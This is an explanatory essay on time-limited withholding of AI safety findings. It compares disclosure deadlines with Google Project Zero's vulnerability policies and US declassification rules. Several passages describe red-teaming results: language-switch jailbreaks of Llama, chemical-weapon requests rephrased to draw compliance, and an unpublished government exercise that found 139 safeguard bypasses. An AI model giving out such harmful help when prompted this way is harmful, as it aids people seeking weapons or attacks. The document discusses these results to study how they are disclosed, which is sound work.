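# Time-limited withholding and deadline-based release of AI safety findings

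## Why AI safety findings are withheld and how they come to be buried

Time-limited withholding is a way to handle AI safety test results that could help someone cause harm. The holder keeps the result from the public for a stated reason and commits in advance to publish it once a fix is in place or a set time has passed. The idea comes from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker first and the public later, a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. AI testing has no practice as well established. A company or agency that decides to withhold a test result can often do so permanently, and outsiders may never learn that the result exists.

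A finding here is a safety-relevant result of testing an AI model. The developer is the company that builds the model, and the evaluator is whoever tests it. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, group evaluators by how independent they are of the developer. Some work at the company, some test under contract to it, and some have no contract with it.

### What an evaluation produces

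Evaluators test a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) by giving it questions and tasks and recording what it does. Some use a fixed set of questions and report a score, while others attack the model, which is called red teaming. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes the 2023 US executive order on AI, which defines red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI ...". Evaluations yield four kinds of finding, which differ in what an attacker would gain from reading them.

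The most concrete kind of finding is a flaw in a model's safeguards, the training and filters that should make it refuse dangerous requests. An input that gets past them is called a jailbreak. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that in 2024, Meta's Llama model would share information about joining terrorist groups if testers asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can fix such a flaw for every user at once. But anyone can download Llama, so a fix in the next version doesn't repair the copies people already have.

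A dangerous capability is something harmful that a model could help with if no safeguard stopped it. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) estimated one such capability with WMDP-Chem, a set of questions that test potentially dangerous chemistry knowledge but are mild enough not to trigger a model's filters. Two OpenAI models of the time, o1 and GPT-4o, answered 70 to 75% correctly, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 45%. Bowen and colleagues then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might type. GPT-4o complied with half of them. The other three models complied with fewer than 15%, including o1, which had about the same knowledge as GPT-4o. These models are long out of date, but the comparison still shows why a capability and a safeguard flaw are separate findings. Better refusals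 would lower GPT-4o's compliance rate, but the model would still have the chemistry knowledge, and a jailbreak could give users access to it.

A harmful tendency is something the model is prone to do even when the user intends no harm, such as confidently stating falsehoods. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, had testers try to make a travel-planning chatbot confidently give false information, such as driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. The case for withholding a finding that a chatbot invents routes is weak, because the finding could help travellers and is of little use to an attacker.

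The test material itself also counts as a finding here, because evaluators often have reason to keep it private even when they publish the scores. Developers train models on text from the internet, so if that text includes a test's questions and answers, a later model can score well by recall, and the score no longer measures what the evaluator intended. NIST printed its test prompts in full. They include a request for July 4th hamburgers that suit someone with a nut allergy, and the only harm in publishing them was that later models might train on them. The questions that Bowen and colleagues rewrote are harder to publish because they amount to a list of well-phrased requests for help with chemical weapons.

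### Reasons for keeping quiet

The danger in such material is usually called an information hazard, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (2011) defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. *Types of information hazards*, a summary of his typology on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists among others data hazards (specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen), idea hazards (a general idea that is risky even without the details) and attention hazards (pointing people towards something potent, even if it is already public). AI findings can fall under any of these. The full text of a working jailbreak is a data hazard. The finding that Gujarati gets past Llama's safeguards is an idea hazard, and cutting the transcripts from a report would not remove it. A high chemistry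 score is an attention hazard because it shows a weapon maker which model to try, even though it contains nothing he could use directly.

The main honest reason to withhold a safety finding is that someone could misuse it. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks. Security is a related reason, because a test report may describe how a developer's filters decide what to block or how a government checks models for weapons knowledge, and an attacker could study either. A third reason is to keep test questions out of training data.

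These reasons can lapse, as when a developer fixes the jailbreak or withdraws the model, or an evaluator retires the test. Withholding means keeping a finding from the public for a stated reason, with or without an end date. Burial is withholding that never ends, by intent or by neglect, after the reason has lapsed or where there never was one. Secrecy terms without an end date make it easy for withholding to become burial. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that Anthropic's bug bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks forbids participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without the company's consent.

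The holder may also have reasons that have nothing to do with public safety. Developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside red teaming, so admitting a serious jailbreak damages their reputation. Liability is another reason. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote legal scholars who warned that a written record of a model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". They also report that in 2026, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US government shut down access to it over an alleged jailbreak limited to cyberattacks. A developer that learned of a comparable flaw the week before a launch would have an obvious commercial motive to withhold it.

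Outsiders have little way to tell whether a developer is withholding a finding because it is dangerous or because it is embarrassing. A developer with a dangerous result would announce that publication would be dangerous, and a developer with a merely embarrassing one would gain by announcing the same. If both are equally likely to do so, then by Bayes' rule the announcement is not evidence either way, so an outsider who thought beforehand that one such case in three was self-serving should still think so afterwards. In practice some people will not lie, so the announcement is weak evidence that the finding is dangerous. Seeing the finding would settle the question, but it is secret.

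The severity of a finding does not show whether a company withheld it to prevent harm or to avoid embarrassment, because the worst jailbreaks are also the most embarrassing, and a company can have both motives. *Information Hazards*, a table of Bostrom's types on the Alignment Forum, includes "embarrassment hazard", so a company that classifies an embarrassing result as an information hazard is not misusing the term.

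Sometimes the person who reports a finding cannot tell why nothing happens. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of harmful requests, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. The inbox may have been understaffed, the legal department may have preferred not to acknowledge the report, or the company may even have fixed the flaw without telling him. Longpre and Appel note that many independent researchers do not report the flaws they find at all, because they lack legal protection and have no established way to report them.

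### The unpublished red-teaming report of October 2024

The best-documented case of non-publication involves a government. In October 2024 a group of testers spent two days attacking AI systems at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security, in Arlington, Virginia. The Decoder describes the exercise as part of NIST's ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), in collaboration with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises AI evaluations. The organisers' own account a year later, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), credits Humane Intelligence and an "undisclosed U.S. government partner".

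Kennedy and colleagues chose the testers from the 30 highest scorers in an earlier online round, open to any adult US resident, that enrolled 457 people. The Decoder reports that around 40 people attended the conference exercise. One tester recalls in a blog post, *Red Teaming 2*, that staff from the federal cybersecurity agency, the White House science office and NIST were there, and remarks that developers now have to worry about a humanities PhD who can break their models.

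Four companies had put forward systems for testing, including Llama, a modelling platform from Anote, Synthesia's generator of video avatars and a security system from Robust Intelligence, now part of Cisco. Working in two teams, the testers tried to draw harmful output from the systems in six categories of risk. They also had to judge whether AI 600-1, NIST's framework for the risks of generative AI, was a useful guide to this sort of testing.

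The testers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder. Besides the Llama result, they got systems to disclose personal data and give guidance for cyberattacks. They reportedly concluded that some of the framework's categories were too vague to use in practice.

WIRED reported in August 2025 that NIST had not published a finished report on AI red teaming. The Decoder's summary of the story does not name the people who explained why. Several told WIRED that NIST withheld the findings to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST staff member said that releasing such studies had also been "very difficult" under President Biden, and compared the situation to the political suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. One participant suspected hostility to work on diversity, equity and inclusion. Another theory was that the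 government's interest had shifted to weapons of mass destruction. NIST and its parent, the Department of Commerce, declined to comment. In July 2025, the Trump administration had released an AI action plan that called for this kind of red teaming and for removing diversity, misinformation and climate change from NIST's risk framework.

None of the reported reasons is that the findings were too dangerous to publish. That reason could have been given, since the report contained 139 working attacks, and an outsider could not have refuted it. But it would not have justified withholding the whole report, because the verdict on the framework, which also went unpublished, could hardly have helped an attacker.

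There is no sign that NIST has released the report since. In November 2025 it published a pilot report on ARIA, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), but the abstract describes only the programme's three test scenarios (television spoilers, meal planning and travel), not the conference exercise. As of June 2026, NIST's web page for the programme, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, had no report on the exercise, but this is weak evidence because the page also lacked the pilot report. NIST's list of publications by one of the pilot report's authors runs to September 2026 and has nothing on the exercise, but it covers only one person. The report may have been released elsewhere.

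In a later episode in the same department, the motive is harder to judge because security was a plausible one. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main unit for testing models before release, used to publish its assessments. In June 2026 Trump administration officials told it to stop while they put a new executive order into effect, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by the Hindustan Times. The story's sources described both real worry about models that can carry out cyberattacks and a struggle among officials over who would control model testing. By November the unit had a new name and was still not publishing, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Congress had begun asking why in August, and the White House did not respond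 to the Associated Press's specific questions about the unit. Officials had tied the halt to a temporary task, but after five months it had no public end date.

### The proposal and the two ways it can fail

A release deadline would give the withholding an end date. In the simplest form of the proposal, whoever decides to withhold a finding sets a release date when recording it, and publishes on that date, or sooner if mitigation comes first. Mitigation is any change that removes or greatly reduces the harm the finding could enable, such as a patch, a new safeguard or the withdrawal of the model. The date is set early so that the holder chooses it before knowing how inconvenient publication will be.

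Researchers have already proposed parts of this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want confidentiality agreements to let researchers describe their work at a high level after a fix or a set period, while full prompts and harmful outputs stay secret. This would permit publication but not require it. Longpre and Appel come closer to a timetable by proposing a coordination centre that would set disclosure periods for sensitive flaws and handle requests to extend them.

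A deadline for releasing the 2024 report would have had to withstand a change of administration. Google's Project Zero gives vendors 90 days to fix the software flaws it finds. Counted from the end of the conference on 26 October 2024, that period would have ended on 24 January 2025, four days after the new president took office. The decision would have fallen to the administration that, according to anonymous accounts, the report's holders did not want to provoke.

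In those circumstances the finding might have stayed buried anyway. The new officials could have ignored the date, extended it repeatedly, or published a version with no substance. A holder who sees a deadline coming can also avoid writing the finding down. The opposite failure is publishing on the set date when the finding would still give real help to someone seeking to cause harm. If even a few of the 139 attacks still worked in January 2025, prompt publication would have made them available to anyone. A longer delay lowers that risk but gives the holder more time to let the finding disappear.

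## How release deadlines work for software vulnerabilities

A software vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Under the older form of coordinated disclosure, the vendor (the company or volunteer project that makes the software) decided when the public would hear about a vulnerability. Google's security researchers followed this practice for more than ten years before adopting release deadlines. Project Zero (2019), the Google team that searches for such flaws, recalls that many fixes took more than six months to reach users and that some never came.

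In *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure*, Evans, Grosse and colleagues (2010), then on Google's security team, wrote that vendors were using what was usually called "responsible" disclosure to delay fixes indefinitely, sometimes for years. Attackers often found the same flaws in the meantime. They proposed a limit of 60 days for a critical flaw in widely used software, and later added that they did not mean it as a punishment. After 60 days, they thought, users were better off knowing enough to protect themselves, for instance by switching off the affected service. This is Google's account, and it gives no figures for the years before deadlines.

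Google's Project Zero started in 2014 and gave vendors 90 days. When Google (2015) extended that deadline to the rest of its security research, it called 90 days a middle-of-the-road choice. Yahoo also allowed 90 days. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerability reports from researchers, allowed 120 days, and CERT/CC, which passes reports between researchers and vendors, allowed 45.

### One flaw under the 2021 rule

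From 2021 to November 2026, Project Zero followed a rule it called 90+30. The vendor had 90 days to release a patch, an update that removes the flaw. If it did, Project Zero waited another 30 days before publishing the technical details, to give users time to install it. For a flaw reported on 27 February 2026, the 90 days would run out on 28 May.

If the vendor released a patch on day 60 (28 April), Project Zero would publish the details 30 days later, on 28 May. A vendor that needed more time could ask for a grace period, but only before the deadline passed and only if it expected to have a patch within 14 more days, by 11 June. If it then released the patch on day 100 (7 June), Project Zero would publish the details on day 120 (27 June). The 10 days used after the deadline would be subtracted from the 30 days for installation, so users would have 20 days to install the patch.

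If a vendor had no patch and could not promise one by 11 June, the details would be published on 28 May, while its users were still exposed. The same would happen if the vendor never replied.

If the vendor announced on 20 March that it would not fix the flaw, Project Zero would publish the flaw at once, along with an assessment of the vendor's response. Project Zero reasons that a flaw the vendor refuses to fix should count as an ordinary bug, which people may discuss freely. The team believes vendors now assess its reports more carefully as a result. The rule also stops a vendor from dismissing a flaw as harmless while still expecting secrecy. Project Zero also publishes at once if a vendor says it *cannot* fix the flaw, but the reasoning is weaker in that case. A vendor can believe that a flaw is dangerous and have no way to repair it, much as Meta cannot repair the copies of Llama that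 people have already downloaded.

Project Zero reported three flaws in Imagination's PowerVR graphics technology on 27 February 2026. Its public tracker, *Reporting Transparency*, shows that Imagination fixed two of them in 84 days and the third in 101. If Imagination asked for the grace period, the details of the third were due on 27 June.

Google added the grace period in February 2015 after vendors complained, including one whose monthly update was scheduled for two days after a deadline. It also moved deadlines that fell on a weekend or a US public holiday to the next working day. For flaws that attackers were already using, the team shortened the 90-day deadline to 7 days and the grace period to 3.

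### Project Zero's record to July 2025

By 29 July 2025, Project Zero's tracker held 2,131 flaws with a 90-day deadline, not counting those that vendors had declined to fix. Project Zero had published 95 of them (4.5%) before users could get a patch. Of the 1,927 flaws since the grace period began, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within the grace period, and Project Zero published the remaining 60 without a patch. The team counts both groups of fixes as "under deadline", which gives a rate of 96.9%.

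That figure is due in large part to the grace period. Subtracting one set of numbers from the other leaves 204 flaws from before February 2015, of which Project Zero published 35, or 17%, without a patch. Since then, vendors have missed the 90-day deadline for 298 of 1,927 flaws, or 15%. So the share of flaws patched within 90 days has barely changed in a decade, and most of the drop in unpatched publications comes from patches released in the extra two weeks. Some of those vendors might have patched sooner without the extra time.

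Google reported faster improvement at the start. Of the first 154 flaws fixed, 85% were fixed within 90 days. The share was 95% for the 73 flaws that were both filed and fixed after 1 October 2014. But Google made this count in February 2015, about 135 days after that date, and included only flaws that had already been fixed. A flaw reported in December that took six months to fix would not have been counted.

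The better comparison is with the period before deadlines, when fixes often took more than six months. Project Zero also mentions two vendors, which it does not name: one responded 40% faster over seven years, and the other doubled the frequency of its security updates. Vendors may have had reasons other than deadlines to speed up over those years.

In judging whether findings get buried, whether Project Zero kept to its deadlines matters more than how quickly flaws were patched. Project Zero lists ten extensions in 2,103 cases, which came from five episodes. The longest was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors, which stayed private for 216 days. Four flaws in Exynos modems stayed private for 136 to 174 days, and a flaw from 2016 for 145. The other four extensions were for flaws that attackers were already using, which had a 7-day deadline. One of these stayed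 private for 23 days and the other three for about 100. All ten extensions ended in publication. One reason may be that Project Zero seldom has anything to lose by publishing, because the embarrassment usually falls on another company. An AI developer that tests its own model would be disclosing problems with its own product.

### Whether publishing unfixed flaws helps attackers

Project Zero has often had to defend publishing flaws that users cannot yet patch. It argues that this makes little difference to attackers in the short term. An attack on a modern device usually needs a chain of several flaws, and a typical report describes only one. An attacker would have to find the rest and make the whole chain reliable. Anyone with the skill to do that could find flaws without Project Zero's help, or use other recently published ones that work just as well. Less skilled attackers prefer to wait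 for a flaw that needs little extra work, or for someone to leak a finished attack.

The team adds that a patch usually arrives soon after a missed deadline, so the period of exposure is short. It says attackers have reused its reports on unpatched vulnerabilities at about the same rate as its reports on patched ones, but gives no figures.

Readers can check the claim about late patches because Project Zero now announces that a flaw exists within about a week of reporting it, a practice Willis (2025) introduced in July 2025. By 3 November 2026, nine of the flaws reported that year had passed day 90 without a patch. Vendors fixed three of them 4, 5 and 11 days late. The other six still had no fix. One in a Samsung product was 2 days past its deadline, one in Android was 42 days past, and four in Google's Pixel phones were 98 to 141 days past. So in five of the nine cases the patch did not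 come soon. If Project Zero followed its own rule, the details of the Pixel flaws had been public since the summer. The longest delays on the list were Google's, and Google employs the Project Zero team, which is at least a sign that the team is even-handed.

The argument also depends on how much work an attacker still has to do after reading the report. When Project Zero made the argument, that work took skilled people a long time, which is less true now that language models can do part of it. The argument also applies poorly to some AI findings. The text of a working jailbreak is a complete attack that a reader only has to paste into the model, so it is more like the easily exploited flaws that Project Zero says opportunistic attackers wait for.

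### Evidence from outside Google

Independent research supports the idea that vendors release patches faster once a flaw is public. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus to compare how quickly vendors released patches before and after disclosure. They estimated that disclosure raised the instantaneous probability of a patch, which is roughly the chance that a vendor still without one will release it that day, to nearly two and a half times its earlier level. For example, if that chance had been a steady 1% a day, the average wait would fall from 100 days to about 40.

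This is an effect of actual disclosure, though, while a deadline works mainly by threatening disclosure. A vendor may respond less to a threat three months away than to a flaw already in the news. The data also come from the 2000s, when vendors had less practice at releasing updates.

The other argument for deadlines is the risk of rediscovery, meaning that someone else finds the flaw while it is still secret. A slow fix does little harm if only the vendor and the researcher know about the flaw. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often rediscovery happens and reached different results.

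*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, examined more than 200 exploits (working attacks on a flaw) that a private research group had kept secret. It estimated that outsiders had found and published about 5.7% of the underlying flaws after a year, and that an exploit lasted 6.9 years on average. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) looked for duplicates among more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software, including Chrome, Firefox and Android, and estimated that a second party independently discovered 15 to 20% of flaws within a year.

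The figures probably differ because they measure different things. The RAND figure leaves out anyone who found a flaw and told nobody, as a careful attacker would. Herr and colleagues counted reports on popular products that many people examine with similar tools, so flaws in them may have been easier to find twice.

If rediscovery is equally likely on every day of the year, RAND's annual rate implies about a 1.4% chance of rediscovery within a 90-day deadline, and a rate of 20% a year implies about 5%. The chance could be higher for some products because discoveries tend to bunch together. Herr and colleagues put it at 20% within 90 days for Android. On the lower estimates, waiting a few months carried little danger. Google replied that its researchers kept running into flaws that attackers were already using. Willis (2020) calls these cases "bug collisions" and says they happened regularly,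 but does not say how often.

### The change of November 2026

On 13 November 2026, Project Zero replaced its 90+30 policy with one that Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, calls "Full X". The team now publishes the details of a flaw X days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. X is currently 90 and falls to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. Vendors no longer get a grace period or 30 extra days after a patch.

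Flaws that attackers are already using stay under Google's separate 7-day policy. Project Zero may also publish early if someone else has made the details public, and will do so if the vendor asks. It still expects to allow rare exceptions like those it made for Spectre and Meltdown. The table shows the day the details would come out under each version.

| Vendor's patch | 90+30 | Full 90 | Full 60 | Full 30 |
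| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day 20 | Day 50 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 60 | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 83 | Day 113 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 100, with grace period | Day 120 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Never | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |

For now, the new rule gives vendors that patch quickly more time to get the patch to users than the old rule did. A vendor that patches on day 20 now has 70 days instead of 30, while one that patches on day 83 has a week.

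Project Zero had already tried a 90-day rule of this kind in 2020, with a grace period. Willis expected vendors to patch earlier, since each day they saved would leave more time for users to install the patch. A year later, Willis (2021) reported no significant change in how long patches took, and the team replaced the rule with 90+30. It also planned to shorten the deadline gradually, perhaps to 84+28 in 2022, but it was still giving vendors 90 days in November 2026. This is some evidence that fixing the publication date does not by itself make vendors patch faster, though the steps to 60 and 30 days remain untested.

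Silvanovich gives three reasons for the change, all of them effects of AI models on security research. One is that attackers find flaws faster and several people are now more likely to find the same flaw. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how Himanshu Anand, a security analyst, was the eleventh person in six weeks to report a flaw that let customers of an online shop pay nothing. In another case, a researcher had agreed with Linux distributors to keep a flaw secret for five days while they prepared patches, but within hours other people had independently found and published the same class of flaw.

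Google's *Expanding Transparency* says the company's bug bounty now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. The total number of reports has presumably risen too, and Google does not say what share are duplicates. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure* quotes Anthropic as saying that it sees more rediscovery as models improve. Neither source gives a rate that can be compared with the 2017 estimates. I still think the rediscovery rate has probably risen, because people who run similar models on the same code will tend to find the same mistakes.

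Silvanovich's next reason is that an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program and work out what the vendor repaired. This used to take experienced people days. According to The Decoder, Anand used a language model to do it in 30 minutes for a patch to the web framework React. This is one expert's result on one patch, but Project Zero's working assumption is now that attackers need no time at all. If that is right, the old 30-day wait did not hide the details from anyone trying to find them, and users who had not installed the patch were in danger from the day it came out.

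The last reason is volume, as Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Under 90+30, the team and the vendor had to agree on whether a flaw was fixed. This could take several rounds of messages per report, especially when the code ran on the vendor's servers and outsiders could not inspect it. Some vendors now also disable a feature instead of repairing it. Project Zero will still record whether a fix exists, but the publication date no longer depends on the answer, so the vendor cannot gain time by disputing it.

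### Objections to the shorter deadline

Before settling on the schedule, Project Zero consulted the vendors that receive most of its reports. The vendors feared that an immediate cut would expose unfixed flaws while they were still improving their processes. They also warned that a vendor with no hope of meeting a deadline might stop trying, and that they would have to fix flaws reported by Project Zero before more serious ones reported by others. Project Zero had already acknowledged that some vendors put its reports ahead of those without a deadline. Silvanovich accepted that secrecy still has some short-term benefit, so the team phased in the change.

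The tracker gives an idea of how many flaws the shorter limits would expose. Of the flaws Project Zero reported in 2026, 46 were reported at least 90 days before 3 November. Vendors fixed 37 of these within 90 days, 21 within 60 and 15 within 30. At that pace, a 60-day rule would publish more than half of them unfixed, and a 30-day rule two thirds. Project Zero defended publishing unfixed flaws on the grounds that there were only a handful. For that to remain true, vendors will have to fix flaws much faster by 2028.

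Outside critics worried most about software maintainers, who have to fix the flaws. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, told followers that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up", according to ITPro. Silvanovich replied that volunteer projects had fixed every flaw her team reported to them in 2026 in less than 30 days, except for one that took 31. The tracker is consistent with her account, since all 25 flaws that took more than 60 days to fix, or still had no fix, were in products from the companies Samsung, Google, Imagination, Apple and Adobe.

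But Project Zero's reports are a small part of what maintainers receive. The security firm VulnCheck counted 100,000 new vulnerabilities in 2026, more than twice the total for 2025. Its head of coordinated disclosure thinks the industry is well past the point where it could simply patch faster. Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys thought the vendors' objection was fair, but told Infosecurity Magazine that the alternative was to let attackers set the deadline.

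### How the published deadlines compare

Three days after Project Zero's announcement, Anthropic set shorter deadlines for flaws its Claude models find in other people's software, in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). OpenAI, which also uses its models to find flaws, chose in 2025 not to set a default deadline.

| Policy | Default deadline | Room for delay |
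| --- | --- | --- |
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days | 14-day grace period; rare exceptions |
| Project Zero, from 13 November 2026 | 90 days, then 60, then 30 | Rare exceptions only |
| Anthropic, for reports from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 for others | 14 days on request; more at its discretion |
| OpenAI, June 2025 | None | No limit |

CERT/CC's 45-day deadline, which Google cited in 2015, was once at the short end of the range of disclosure deadlines. Anthropic now has the same limit for less serious flaws.

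Anthropic's policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, keeps much of what Project Zero has abandoned. Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch before it publishes full technical details. A vendor that is making progress on a patch can ask for 14 more days to finish it. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the limit is 7 days, with a possible 7 more. If a vendor does not answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator and to publish at the deadline.

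As worded, Anthropic's policy is more flexible than Project Zero's. Anthropic "aims" to meet these dates, but may depart from them for a compelling security reason and can adjust them when a repair is exceptionally complex. It says it will explain such changes. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic was already giving maintainers 30 extra days on serious flaws that had passed its old 90-day limit.

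The two organisations also disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect the release date. Silvanovich argues that it should not, because attackers are no more likely to find a serious flaw than a minor one. This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a serious flaw does more harm if attackers find it during the delay. However, it also does more harm if someone publishes it unfixed, and the two effects roughly cancel out. Anthropic's version gives vendors a reason to repair the worst flaws first, but Anthropic usually accepts the vendor's own judgement of severity, so a vendor can gain 15 days by rating a flaw as moderate.

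OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same technology. OpenAI expected its models to find more flaws, and more complex ones, which vendors would need longer to repair, so it set no fixed deadline for publishing. It reserved the right to publish when, for example, it sees a public interest. In practice this comes close to the arrangement Google gave up, because OpenAI can publish if a vendor stalls but does not have to, and the vendor has no date to plan around.

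Google takes a different approach to flaws that outsiders report in its own products. It will automatically publish reports submitted on or after 1 December 2026 that earn a bounty of at least $10,000, once at least 30 days have passed since the fix and 7 since the reward. A flaw that Google never fixes would therefore not be published automatically, but the researcher could still publish it, since Google asks only for reasonable notice.

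The deadlines at Anthropic and OpenAI cover software made by other people. Neither company has applied them to dangerous capabilities or jailbreaks in its own models. Anthropic's policy also generally excludes flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic, so it does not loosen the secrecy terms of the company's bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks.

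## How declassification schedules work for government secrets

Governments and AI developers, unlike Project Zero, may embarrass themselves by releasing their own secrets on schedule. *Two Steps Forward, One Step Back* (David, 2007) traces the large-scale release of old US records to an order that President Clinton signed in April 1995. Agencies declassified a fairly large share of the records they reviewed under the order, but they exempted many high-level documents.

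The current rules are in President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). National Security Council staff began an overhaul in 2022, but it had produced no new policy by late 2024, according to the *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises classification across the government. In August 2026, ISOO's director still named the 2009 order as the source of the rules, in the office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). ISOO's November 2026 list of guidance showed no sign of a replacement.

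### From the stamp to the first release date

Suppose that on 1 September 2026 an official at the National Security Agency (NSA) finishes a report on how well a new AI model can break into computer networks. To classify it, the official needs formal authority, which 1,661 people held in fiscal 2024. The government must own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it, so the official could not classify a developer's in-house test results just because they were alarming. The report must concern one of eight subjects, including intelligence methods and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems related to national security. The official must also be able to describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably cause. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the report stays unclassified.

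The official then marks the report with its level (Confidential, Secret or Top Secret), their name and position (or a personal identifier), a short reason for the classification, and the date or event, such as the model's withdrawal, that will end the secrecy. An official who cannot settle on an earlier date must set it ten years ahead, which here is 1 September 2036. If the information will stay sensitive for longer, the date can be up to 25 years ahead, in 2051. Only information that would identify a human source or reveal key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can start with a longer term.

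Most classified documents never go through a decision like this. Anyone who copies or summarises classified material has to carry its markings into the new document. The government calls this derivative classification. infoDOCKET's *Access to Information* (2016) reports 53,425 original decisions and 52.8 million derivative ones for fiscal 2015. An author who draws on several classified sources must use the latest release date among them. Authors can also take their markings from an agency's classification guide, but ISOO found deficiencies in eight of the nine guides it checked in fiscal 2024, including one that did not properly specify dates or events for declassification.

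The order also forbids officials to classify information, or keep it classified, to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. This is close to a direct ban on burying information, but only people who can read a document can tell whether its classification breaks the rule. The order therefore lets anyone with authorised access challenge a classification, and requires agencies to give challengers an impartial review and protect them from retribution. ISOO's director can also order an agency to declassify something it should not have classified, though the agency can appeal to the president.

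People seem to take such challenges to the government's appeals panel very rarely. In fiscal 2024 the panel decided one, from an employee or other authorised holder of information at the NSA. It upheld the classification but told the agency to mark more precisely which parts were secret. Improper classification may be rare, or staff may be reluctant to accuse their own agency of it. The ban also does little to stop an agency classifying a document that is both dangerous and embarrassing, such as a report of a serious jailbreak, because the danger is a lawful reason to classify it.

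### What the release date does

If nobody extends the date, the NSA report stops being classified on 1 September 2036. Before 2036, an official can move the date to as late as 2051 if the information still meets the standard for classification. Once declassified, the report may stay unpublished in the agency's files until someone requests it, and the agency can still withhold it on other legal grounds. The agency can also classify it again after receiving a request, if it never officially released the report and a senior official takes part in the decision.

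The later dates apply to records the government has judged to have permanent historical value. If the NSA report is one of them and is still classified, its schedule looks like this.

| Date | What is due to happen | What can delay it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 September 2036 | The default ten-year term ends | A longer term at the start, or an extension to as late as 2051 |
| 31 December 2051 | Automatic declassification at 25 years | Nine exemptions, plus several procedural delays |
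| 31 December 2076 | Automatic declassification at 50 years of records exempted earlier | Exemptions for human sources and key weapons concepts, or for other information in extraordinary cases |
| 31 December 2101 | Automatic declassification at 75 years | A further exemption that the appeals panel formally approves |

The nine exemptions at 25 years include intelligence sources and methods, code systems, active war plans, current vulnerabilities of important systems, and information that would help someone make or use weapons of mass destruction. The NSA could probably argue that its report reveals an intelligence method still in use. It would have a harder time arguing that the report describes current vulnerabilities, unless the same software was still in use in 2051.

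The tests for keeping a record secret become stricter as it ages. At the start, an official only has to show that disclosure could reasonably cause damage. At 25 years, the agency must show that release would "clearly and demonstrably" have one of the listed effects. The weapons exemption at that point covers anything that would assist a weapons effort, but at 50 years it covers only key design concepts.

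An agency must request an exemption at least a year before the deadline. It must describe the information, explain why it still needs protection, and propose a new date or a verifiable event for its release. The appeals panel can refuse the request or set an earlier date. An agency can describe the information in a general guide instead of justifying each document separately, or it can ask to exempt a whole series of files if nearly everything in it qualifies.

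ISOO (2026) lists the exemptions approved for each agency. As of August 2026, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) could exempt records from declassification under seven of the nine categories at 25 years, the same seven at 50, and three at 75. The order allows these 75-year exemptions even though the White House's *21st Century Government* described it as establishing for the first time that no record may stay classified indefinitely.

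An agency can also delay release without claiming an exemption. If the NSA report belongs to a block of files whose last record dates from 2031, the deadline for the whole block is the end of 2056, 25 years later. Agencies can take up to five more years for material in formats that are difficult to review, and up to three for records they overlooked.

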